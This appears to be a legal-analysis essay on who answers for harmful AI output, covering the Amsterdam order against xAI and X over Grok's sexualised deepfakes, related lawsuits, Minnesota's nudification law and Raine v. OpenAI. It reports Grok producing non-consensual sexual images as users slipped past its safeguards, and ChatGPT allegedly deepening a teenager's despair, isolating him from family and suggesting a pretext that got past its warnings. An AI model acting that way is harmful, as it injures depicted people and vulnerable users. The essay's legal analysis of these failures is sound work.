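X restricted image generation to paying users on about 9 January. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped the @grok account from editing real people into revealing clothes. Two days later *The Guardian* reported that it could still use Grok to make sexualised videos from photographs of real women and post them on X. xAI said that it strengthened its safeguards again on 20 January.

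Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February demanding that they stop the images. It received no reply and asked the Amsterdam court for an urgent order. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly.

The companies told the judge that they too wanted to prevent such images and that their terms of use prohibited them. The parties disagreed about whether the safeguards worked. In a letter of 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted intimate images of real people without consent, or sexual images of children.

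The two sides met on 9 March. That day Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video, and Grok did not check whether the person had consented. The judge wrote that the companies' denial came on the same day, and news reports repeated this, but the judgment itself dates the letter containing the denial to three days earlier. The discrepancy hardly helps the companies, since they maintained the denial at the hearing on 12 March.

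Offlimits also submitted pictures, made on 9 March, of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. One was clearly sexualised, but the judge could not establish the girl's age because she was fictional, and left open whether the picture was illegal. The judge found it enough that people could use Grok to test the limits of the law.

The companies answered that they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok on X had refused them. This proves little, because the same request can produce different results. They also said that they had not tested requests that mention a child's age, because such tests are illegal. A company may therefore be unable to test its most important safeguard, but then it can't be certain that the safeguard works. The judge thought the companies had claimed too much. They had argued both that Grok could not generate sexual images of children and that nobody could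 guarantee complete success. The companies also left unclear whether the January measures covered Grok's standalone app.

One video and a few pictures are almost no evidence of how often Grok's safeguards failed. But to get an order against future images, Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards were effective, and the companies failed to remove that doubt. It makes sense for the companies to bear the risk of doubt because they could test Grok far more thoroughly than an outside foundation.

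### A duty to prevent and a share of the blame

xAI argued that the user generates the picture and Grok is only the user's tool. OpenAI had lost with much the same argument in Munich, but the Amsterdam judge found a way to avoid the question. Because xAI controls what Grok can do, it is "the appropriate party to prevent the generation and dissemination of unlawful images", whether or not it is also liable for them alongside its users.

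Suppose a user uploads a colleague's photograph and Grok makes a sexual picture of her. A judge who wants to prevent more such pictures needs to know who can stop them. xAI can change the model or its filters, X can disconnect Grok from its website, and the user can stop requesting them. The judge can order each of them to do everything within their power, because one party's duty does not reduce another's.

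To compensate the colleague for the first picture, the judge would instead have to establish what each party did, whether it was at fault and how far it caused her loss. Under comparative fault, the parties' shares must add up to 100 percent. A user who knew that she hadn't agreed might bear most of the blame, and xAI's share might depend on what it knew about earlier abuse and which safeguards it had left out. She could not work out from the Amsterdam ruling what percentage to claim from xAI, because Offlimits had not asked for damages.

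The judge also described xAI as an "internet intermediary", although xAI's own system made the pictures. Jahangir argues that the ruling goes further than the EU's *Russmedia* judgment because Grok generates the content itself. That is true of the facts, but the judge's reasoning depends on control, not authorship. A judge could give a similar order against a company that only hosted the pictures, so the ruling does not settle whether Grok's output is xAI's own content.

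### Personal data and invented children

The judge based the order on two legal grounds. For pictures of real people, the ground was the GDPR. Nobody disputed that Grok had processed the personal data of the person in the test video, and it had done so without checking for consent.

In deciding whether a Dutch court could hear the case, the Amsterdam judge relied on the companies' own privacy policies, in which xAI and X's Irish company named themselves as controllers. The judgment never mentions *Russmedia*, although Jahangir says that the judge applied the same logic. Unlike the Court of Justice in that case, the judge did not examine the companies' purposes and influence. Relying on the policies was quick and hard for the companies to dispute. The reasoning is less satisfactory when applied to X, because the judge described its policy as covering people who use X, and someone in an uploaded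 photograph may never have had an account. The judge also did not consider whether the person who uploads the photograph is a joint controller, which would matter if a victim later sued both.

The GDPR doesn't cover a picture of a child who doesn't exist. For sexual images of children, the judge therefore relied on the general rule on wrongful acts in the Dutch Civil Code, which covers breaches of unwritten standards of proper conduct. Helping people generate such images breaches those standards. The judge found it sufficiently plausible that the companies "unlawfully and culpably contribute to a climate of online transgressive behaviour".

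That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that the order did not depend on liability, because a company that culpably contributes to abuse has itself done something wrong. The best reading of the two passages is that the judge found enough wrongdoing to justify an order but did not attribute any particular picture to xAI. The finding was also provisional, because a Dutch judge in urgent proceedings decides only what seems plausible and does not finally rule on liability.

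### Different orders for three companies

Offlimits had sued xAI and two companies that run X. The judge matched each order to what the company does and to the limits of a Dutch court's authority:

| Company | Role | Order |
|---|---|---|
| X.AI LLC | Develops and offers Grok | Must not generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, or produce or distribute sexual images of children in the Netherlands |
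| X Internet Unlimited Company (Ireland) | Runs X in the European Economic Area and the UK | Must not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches either ban |
| X Corp. (United States) | Runs X elsewhere | Must not offer Grok on X while Grok breaches the ban on undressing people |

The order against X Corp. is narrower because the company does not offer X in the Netherlands. The judge could still act on undressing pictures of Dutch residents, who suffer harm at home even if the pictures spread abroad. He had no authority over pictures of fictional children that circulate only outside the Netherlands, because they have no such victim in the country.

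The judge included the two X companies, although they hadn't generated anything, because people could easily move between X and Grok when viewing, editing and sharing pictures. Neither company had shown that X did more to stop the spread of unlawful pictures than Grok did to stop their creation.

Each company must pay €100,000 for every day it breaks the orders against it, up to €10 million. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) mentions a single cap of €10 million, but the judgment sets one for each company, so the three companies could together owe up to €30 million. The money would go to Offlimits, not to the people in the pictures, because the penalties are meant to make the companies obey. The companies must also tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied.

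The judge remarked that the companies would pay nothing if Grok could not make these images, as they claimed. But the bans make no allowance for occasional failures, and the companies had said that perfect compliance was technically impossible. To avoid any failure, a provider might stop Grok from editing photographs of people altogether, which would also end harmless uses such as replacing a dull background in a holiday photograph.

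Offlimits (2026) says the ban applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the people in its pictures live. The order protects only Dutch residents, but the practical argument is sound because xAI can't protect them alone without knowing who they are. A system that identified everyone in every photograph would raise serious privacy problems.

The order took effect immediately and would have stayed in force during an appeal, but none appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

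### Regulators look at the connection between Grok and X

The European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026 to determine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before adding them, as the act requires. Vergnolle treated the investigation as still open on 3 December, the week in which an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

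Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published by then assessed Grok. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its own service or as a related system. The argument is persuasive for the @grok account, which published its pictures on X. If a platform could leave out a generator because a sister company had built it, each company could treat the risk as the other's problem. The Amsterdam judge dealt with this by giving orders to both companies.

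Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a GDPR investigation in February but appears not to have issued a decision on the images. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also opened an investigation, under the Online Safety Act. On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) published updates on that investigation and on how X handles reports of hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom still had serious concerns about X's removal of that content.

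These investigations can lead to fines or changes in the service, but victims who want compensation have to go to court themselves.

### The people in the photographs

On 2 January 2026 a woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports her allegation that X refused to remove the image. It stayed online for three days without an AI label, and more than a hundred people saw it. She feared that her employer or colleagues would think she had taken the picture herself.

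She sued xAI in the federal court for northern California on 23 January, hoping to represent other victims too. Her complaint makes eleven claims, including defective product design, negligence, invasion of privacy and defamation. It presents the users' requests as predictable and concentrates on what xAI left out. According to the complaint, other companies:

- remove sexual and abusive material from the images they use for training;
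- hire outside experts to look for weaknesses before release;
- block requests that are likely to produce such pictures;
- instruct the model not to make them;
- check finished pictures before displaying them.

The complaint alleges that xAI failed to use these safeguards or used them improperly. Under Grok's published instructions, it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless the instructions specified otherwise. A separate instruction prohibited sexual images of children but, according to the complaint, did not cover fake images of women. If this is accurate, it is good evidence that the problem lay partly in xAI's choices and not only in its users' ingenuity. The complaint goes too far in claiming that each missing safeguard would have prevented all the pictures, because any single safeguard can fail. To succeed in negligence, the woman would need to show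 that reasonable precautions would probably have prevented the pictures of her.

The parties also interpret the January paywall differently. The complaint says that xAI turned abuse into a reason to subscribe, because Grok answered requests for such pictures with a link to a payment page. In Amsterdam, the companies presented it as a safeguard, since paying subscribers could no longer generate images anonymously. Both accounts could be true, because a paywall makes abusers easier to trace but also gives the company income from any who remain.

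The case now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Three of them, including one man, had X accounts and say that Grok publicly posted altered pictures of them in early January. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Those images were not shared on X, so if xAI is liable to her, it would have to be for generating the images rather than for publishing them through the @grok account.

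xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February and took the name SpaceXAI in July, asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas. It relied on X's terms of service, which send disputes to courts there, and said that the three account holders had accepted them by clicking "Got it" on a notice. Unlike the accused neighbour, these victims had contracts with X, even though other people made the requests that harmed them. Their lawyers dispute that they agreed to the relevant terms. One plaintiff joined in 2009, when the terms contained no clause binding users to future changes.

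xAI also wanted to pause the case during related criminal proceedings. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused both requests. That allows the case to continue in California, but it does not settle whether Section 230 protects xAI.

xAI's best argument under Section 230 is that Grok is a neutral tool, as Meta said of its software in *Bouck*. A user chose the photograph and asked for exactly what made the result unlawful, while Grok would have changed the colour of a shirt just as readily. The plaintiffs can answer that the user provided a request, not the picture. The photograph came from someone else too, often the victim, but it was harmless until Grok changed it. On either reading of the material contribution test, the part that does the harm is new and Grok's system made it. xAI's argument therefore seems weaker than that of a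 chatbot provider whose user dictated a false accusation in words.

Even if xAI lost Section 230's protection, a court would still have to decide the users' share of the fault. The users who requested the images acted deliberately, and xAI could ask a jury to place most of the fault on them. In July it sued one of its users, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

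A British case may test both prevention and liability. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, has brought a claim against xAI in the High Court in London over sexualised images that Grok's users generated. In June, Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, described it as a test of whether an AI developer is liable for such images. By late July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, Asato was seeking an order requiring xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. The High Court could follow the Amsterdam approach and consider only who can prevent more images. If it has to decide whether xAI is liable for the existing images, it can't as easily ignore the users' role in creating them.

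## Minnesota's nudification law: placing the duty on the provider by statute

The Amsterdam judge ordered xAI to prevent sexual images of real people without deciding how much responsibility xAI had for each image. A legislature can do the same in advance for every provider. In May 2026, Minnesota became the first American state to ban services that let people make fake nude pictures of real people. xAI sued to stop the law, and on 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues.

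### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating a picture or video so that it shows an intimate part that the original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person. An older Minnesota statute lists the intimate parts, which Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* gives as the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

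The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from allowing a user to nudify a picture with it, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. These two bans make it unnecessary to decide who creates the picture. If the user creates it with Grok, xAI has allowed it, and if xAI's system creates it at the user's request, xAI has acted on the user's behalf. A separate ban on advertising such services applies to everyone.

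The state can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a hundred requests that Grok fulfilled could cost xAI up to $50 million. Under the text of the law, the penalties apply to uses of the service to nudify, not views of the result, although Gizmodo suggests that they could multiply if a picture went viral. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

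The user's contribution still matters under one exception. The bans do not apply if the service requires the user's "technical skill", meaning a substantial use of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment to direct, shape or control the output. This seems to exempt ordinary photo-editing software, because the user does most of the editing. The exception might also help a provider with strong safeguards. If Grok refused nearly every request and only an elaborate trick got past its safeguards, xAI could argue that its service requires skill. The state could answer that getting past a filter is different from shaping a picture. The Munich judges left open a similar question about users who trick a chatbot into producing lyrics.

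Lawmakers could not easily use this method for the accused neighbour, because nobody can tell from a chatbot's text whether the neighbour stole the bicycle. A fake nude, by contrast, can be recognised by comparing it with the original picture.

### Why the law targets the provider

Three women told a legislative committee in February that a man they knew and trusted had used nudification technology on them and dozens of others. He had taken one of the pictures from a private Facebook account. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that laws against such users are not enough. Prosecutors need an offender they can identify and bring before a Minnesota court, but according to evidence the legislature received, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. Removal rules help only after someone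 has found the picture, and only if the website cooperates.

The three witnesses did know, so their experience is poor evidence that anonymity is a problem. It is better evidence of how many people one user can harm when software makes the pictures. The state also argues that the injury happens when the system makes the picture, before anyone shares it. Its lawyers compare laws against distribution to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

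The state also cited xAI's complaint, which said that the company had made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests. The state took this as proof that existing laws were failing. The figures are ambiguous because they count only what xAI caught, not what it missed. They also concern children, whereas all three witnesses were adults. But an arrest comes after the picture exists, which supports the state's main argument.

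### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, report that it did not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent. It argued that the law went much further and violated the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. The Justice Department supported xAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

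xAI first asked for an emergency order to block the law before it took effect. In his *Order* (2026), Frank, the federal judge in charge of the case, refused on 31 July. He pointed out that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and then filed its motion three days before the deadline, which suggested that the harm was not immediate.

On 4 September Frank also refused to block the law for the rest of the lawsuit. He again relied on the delay, found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and held that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and promised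 to consider them fully later. His refusals therefore do not establish that the law is constitutional, or that a state may place this duty on providers.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank refused to suspend the law during the appeal, as Miller (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, but the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states, agreed to do so on 2 October. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider the chance of success before granting such an order, so the appeal judges may have thought xAI's case a serious one, but nobody outside the court can tell which argument persuaded them. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*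 (2026) describes the law itself as on hold. xAI had originally asked only for protection against enforcement against itself, so other companies may still have to obey.

While in force, the law affected Grok. xAI told Frank that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*). Grok had already changed there before the September ruling, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*.

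### Who creates the picture?

xAI and Minnesota describe Grok in much the same way. In its complaint, xAI called the output "images and videos that users create" and referred to Grok's image generator as a "tool" and a "product". It had used the same description in Amsterdam, to argue that users were responsible. In Minnesota it uses the description to argue that the law restricts speech.

The state's lawyers accept that Grok is a tool and conclude that xAI has no speech of its own to protect. They cite *Dyroff*, the Section 230 case about a website and a drug dealer, to argue that tools for other people's communication are "not content in and of themselves". They add that "[f]acilitating content generation by users is all that Grok Imagine does".

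That sentence would be very useful to xAI in a different case, because the website won in *Dyroff*. Minnesota's law expressly does not affect Section 230, which a state could not override anyway. Alan Rozenshtein explains in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that only Congress can make platforms responsible for what their users create. If someone sued xAI over a nudified picture, xAI could therefore quote the state's own lawyers to argue that the user had provided it. The court would then have to decide whether the user had, a question the legislature avoided.

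xAI has not raised Section 230 against the nudification law. Its sister company X had tried this against another Minnesota law, on election deepfakes, and lost that claim in December 2025. As FindLaw reports, the judge held that X lacked standing to bring it before the state had enforced the law. xAI could still use Section 230 as a defence if the state or a victim sued.

Each way of describing the picture helps a provider in some areas of law and harms it in others:

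| Description | Section 230 | First Amendment | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user creates the picture with the provider's tool | Good defence for the provider | The provider must rely mainly on its users' rights | The tool looks like a product, though the provider can blame misuse |
| The provider creates the picture as its own expression | No defence | The provider has rights of its own | The provider can argue that a picture is an idea, not a product |
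| The provider's system generates the picture, but nobody at the company expresses anything by it | Probably no defence | Users' rights remain, but the provider's own claim is weak | Strongest case for treating the system as a product |

xAI can use the first description consistently. It can say that users create the pictures, that Section 230 protects it from liability for them, and that the law restricts those users' speech. The cost is that a "tool" and a "product" can have a defective design, and a federal court in Florida has already treated a chatbot app as a product. If xAI later claimed Grok's pictures as its own expression to avoid product liability, it would undermine its Section 230 defence.

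xAI also faces a difficulty in relying on its users' rights. The state argues that xAI can't represent its users because its terms prohibit the pictures that the law bans. This is a good argument for users who want to digitally undress a stranger, but much less convincing for someone who wants a picture of a politician without a shirt, which xAI would willingly sell.

The third description suits the state best, because a company can create a picture, in Section 230's sense, without having a message to express. Minnesota could argue that xAI's system makes the pictures, that making them automatically isn't xAI's speech, and that the system is a product. Elsewhere in the same brief, its lawyers say that with such technology a person's "technical, artistic, and expressive contributions are irrelevant", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that users do all the creating.

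The state could keep the first description if it persuaded a court that a duty not to offer a feature does not treat xAI as a publisher. Section 230 would then not block the duty, whoever created the picture. But xAI could reasonably reply that the duty depends on what each picture shows. A court could also disregard the labels. Klasfeld (2026) reports in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* that Frank wrote of "users who create such images", but he was explaining the public interest and did not rule on authorship.

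Calling Grok a tool doesn't defeat the free-speech claim either, because a ban on a tool can restrict the people who use it. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor, says in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that courts may have to consider the rights of the company, the person who writes the prompt and the people who receive the picture. The state argues that judges should apply a more lenient test because its law regulates what a tool can do, not what a picture conveys. That argument is only partly convincing, since nobody can tell whether Grok broke the law without looking at the picture.

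### Pictures the law need not ban

xAI's most persuasive argument is that the law is overbroad, meaning that it prohibits too much lawful speech along with the pictures it may properly ban. Kosseff thinks the argument strong. The law has no exception for consent, its list of body parts is long, and it can cover satire of public officials.

Suppose an online shop lets customers see how its swimwear would look on them. A woman uploads a photograph of herself in jeans and gets a realistic picture of herself in a swimsuit. The new picture shows her inner thighs, which the original did not, so the shop appears to have broken the law. The state answers the consent problem by saying that an adult who wants a nude picture can take one, but that doesn't help a customer who wants to see a swimsuit on herself before buying it.

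xAI's example of satire is a picture of two governors, one of them a former governor, as sumo wrestlers. The state replies that the law exempts parody because it covers only realistic pictures. But the definition asks whether people would believe that the *body part* belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene took place. A viewer may know that the governors never wrestled and still suppose that their chests look like that. The state also says that a satirist could use Photoshop, which protects satire only for people who know how to use it.

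To have the whole law struck down, xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state points out that xAI has given a few examples and no figures, while many of the pictures the law targets, such as those of children, have no constitutional protection. This argument may be enough to save the law, but it would do little to address the law's effect on the swimwear shop.

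Most of these faults come from how the law is drafted, not from making providers responsible. The legislature could exclude swimwear, for example, or ban only sexual images. A consent exception would be harder to apply, since Grok can't check for consent.

A more basic objection is that the law has no defence for careful providers. xAI could take every reasonable precaution and still owe a penalty if one request got through. The state's lawyers answer that xAI admits it can switch the feature off and shouldn't ignore the consequences of its own technology. That answer justifies a strict duty better than it justifies a $500,000 penalty for a single failure, although that amount is a maximum and a court could impose less. Minnesota could add a defence for reasonable safeguards, but courts would then have to examine how the user got past them and who was more at fault, which is much of what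 the present law avoids.

### Other ways to divide the duty

According to Levy and Ortutay, Texas makes the owner of a website or app liable if the owner knew that the person in the picture had not consented, or failed to take the picture down promptly when told about it. A careful company is safer under this rule than under Minnesota's, but the victim may have to prove what the company knew.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites and apps to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Like other notice rules, this works better against a post than against a generator that can make a new picture a minute later. It also does not cover pictures that the user never posts.

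Like Minnesota, the European Union has banned AI nudification apps. The ban, an amendment to its AI Act, has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Regulators enforce the Act through fines, so a person depicted in an image who wanted compensation would need to sue under another law, such as the GDPR.

Virginia and Oregon had no law like Minnesota's to enforce. On 23 November 2026 they sued SpaceX, X Corp. and the companies formerly called xAI under their ordinary consumer protection laws. Both states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). This approach also avoids the question of who created the pictures, because the companies themselves made the assurances about safety. But a company can avoid such claims by promising less,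 without making its system any safer.

Oregon therefore also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. This claim is closer to Minnesota's law, but Oregon would have to persuade a court that the safeguards were inadequate, while Minnesota would only have to show that Grok produced a banned picture.

SpaceX replied that users had deliberately got around its protections. This is a better answer to the claim that Grok was unsafe than to the claim that the companies misled people. If the companies had promised the public that Grok would not undress real people, that promise could be false even if only determined users got past the safeguards, though much will depend on the exact wording.

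The maximum penalties are far lower than Minnesota's, at $2,500 for each wilful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately, so the total would depend on the companies' conduct and not directly on how many pictures users requested.

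## Raine v. OpenAI: long conversations in which the user is the person harmed

The people who asked Grok for sexual images were harming others, but in *Raine v. OpenAI* the person who died was the user, a sixteen-year-old boy. His parents say ChatGPT echoed and deepened his despair over several months. OpenAI says he was ill before he first used ChatGPT and that he misused it.

Adam Raine died by suicide in California on 11 April 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), list the claims as wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and finally gave him instructions. Epstein Becker Green's *The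 Dark Side of AI* quotes the complaint as calling his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

In one exchange about Adam's brother, ChatGPT replied that the brother might love Adam but had "only met the version of you you let him see", according to court records that PolitiFact quotes. It added that it had seen everything and was still his friend. Adam was already lonely, and the reply gave him a reason to think that his family couldn't help. This kind of private amplification is harder to trace than an invented witness to a bicycle theft. No single sentence in the reply is clearly false or unlawful, and a lonely person might find any one of them comforting. The parents' case depends on the combined effect of such replies over months.

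The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The first figure is weak evidence of encouragement, because ChatGPT writes long replies and every referral to a suicide hotline adds to the total. The flags matter more because, if the figure is right, OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

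### OpenAI's answer

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death, that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it (Claims Journal (2025)). He had also written that people around him ignored him when he reached out to them.

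OpenAI blamed the death at least partly on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* lists the terms he allegedly broke, which require a parent's consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The terms also say that people use ChatGPT at their own risk. OpenAI added that Adam had failed to heed warnings, that others had failed to respond to his distress, and that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing. It also pleaded Section 230, which is a difficult defence because its own system composed the text.

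The hundred referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard worked many times and that the system kept talking to a boy it had repeatedly identified as being in danger. The parents say he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. The *New York Times* reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had itself suggested one of those reasons, which would weaken any claim by OpenAI that he tricked the system.

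On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The admission is useful to the parents, though a statement from August does not prove what OpenAI knew in April.

Outsiders can't yet check the two accounts against the whole conversation. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company had filed the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

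### A growing group of cases in San Francisco

Seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o followed in November 2025. On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve California cases, including *Raine*, under one judge. OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) paused all twelve until that judge was appointed, and barred further argument in the meantime about whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

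By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more in litigation that could last years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more were filed on 14 October. By early December 2026, no ruling on Section 230 or causation in these cases had been reported, and no jury had heard *Raine*.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states filed separate suits on the same day in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. A state can prove that a company misled the public without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, so these cases may avoid the hardest question in *Raine*.

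### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability in American law, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The families want this rule applied because they would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI acted carelessly. Courts developed the rule in cases about physical goods such as cars, tools and bottles, so a court must first decide whether an app is a product.

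Sewell Setzer, who was fourteen, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of her claims continue, as Dupré reported in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*.

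Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. The developer argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. According to the National Law Review, Conway let the developer assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. The developer had not relied on Section 230 in that motion, so she did not address whether that defense would have succeeded.

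Her distinction suits age checks better than the reply about Adam's brother. That reply is expression, but it is also what a model produces after training that rewards agreement and warmth. The California plaintiffs try to have it treated as a matter of design by alleging general features: a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms, flattery, prompts to keep talking and availability at all hours. This argument works if they can show that the model routinely flatters distressed users, but it is weaker if their only evidence is one terrible paragraph, because a court could then say that they are really suing over words.

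Conway's ruling does not bind California judges. Judge Carolyn Kuhl took a different view of a similar question in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), rejecting strict product liability for social media apps but letting negligence claims over their design continue. A young woman who said she became addicted to the apps as a child has since won a verdict in that litigation, and Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the companies failed to overturn it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a software-based service. If a judge agrees, the families would lose their strict product liability claims, which are easier to prove, but could still try to prove negligence.

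They will get no further help from *Garcia*, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As AI Productivity notes, a settlement sets no precedent.

### Defects and warnings

If ChatGPT is a product, California law gives the Raines two ways to prove that its design was defective. They can show that it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, in which case OpenAI must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The California Supreme Court set out both tests in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

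The second test seems the better fit, because people have no settled expectations about how a chatbot should treat a suicidal teenager. It also requires comparing the chatbot with other designs. OpenAI could have ended the conversation, withheld the memory feature from minors or alerted a parent. Each has drawbacks. Ending the conversation may leave a user alone when no one else is awake to talk to, and an alert could endanger a child whose parents are the problem.

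In September 2025, weeks after the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which can notify parents when a teenager may be in distress. California doesn't let plaintiffs use such later improvements to prove negligence, so that companies have no reason to delay them. Since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, plaintiffs have been able to use them in strict liability claims. The Raines could therefore cite the controls as evidence that a safer design was practicable in their strict liability claims, but not to prove negligence.

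A failure-to-warn claim concerns risks that the company knew of or could have known from the science of the time. In its terms, OpenAI warns users not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth. A parent would learn from this that the output may be inaccurate, but not that a child might come to depend on the chatbot or that its safeguards might weaken as a conversation lengthens. The Raines would still have to show that a better warning would have made a difference, which is more plausible for the parents, who could have taken the app away, than for Adam.

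### When misuse is a defence

OpenAI's terms prohibit the use Adam made of ChatGPT, but product liability depends on whether the maker could foresee that use. Car makers, for example, have to allow for crashes even though cars aren't meant to be crashed. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so "highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extreme misuse can reduce the damages by a percentage the jury decides.

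OpenAI will find it hard to meet the stricter standard. It had written rules for how its models should respond to talk of suicide, which is strong evidence that it expected such talk. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate came after Adam's death, but nothing suggests that people had only just begun to confide in ChatGPT.

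OpenAI's argument about evading safeguards is better. A company may foresee that people will mention suicide without foreseeing every way to get past its precautions. But if, as the parents claim, a distressed teenager could get past them by giving an innocent reason for asking, the weakness was easy to find. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, who said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

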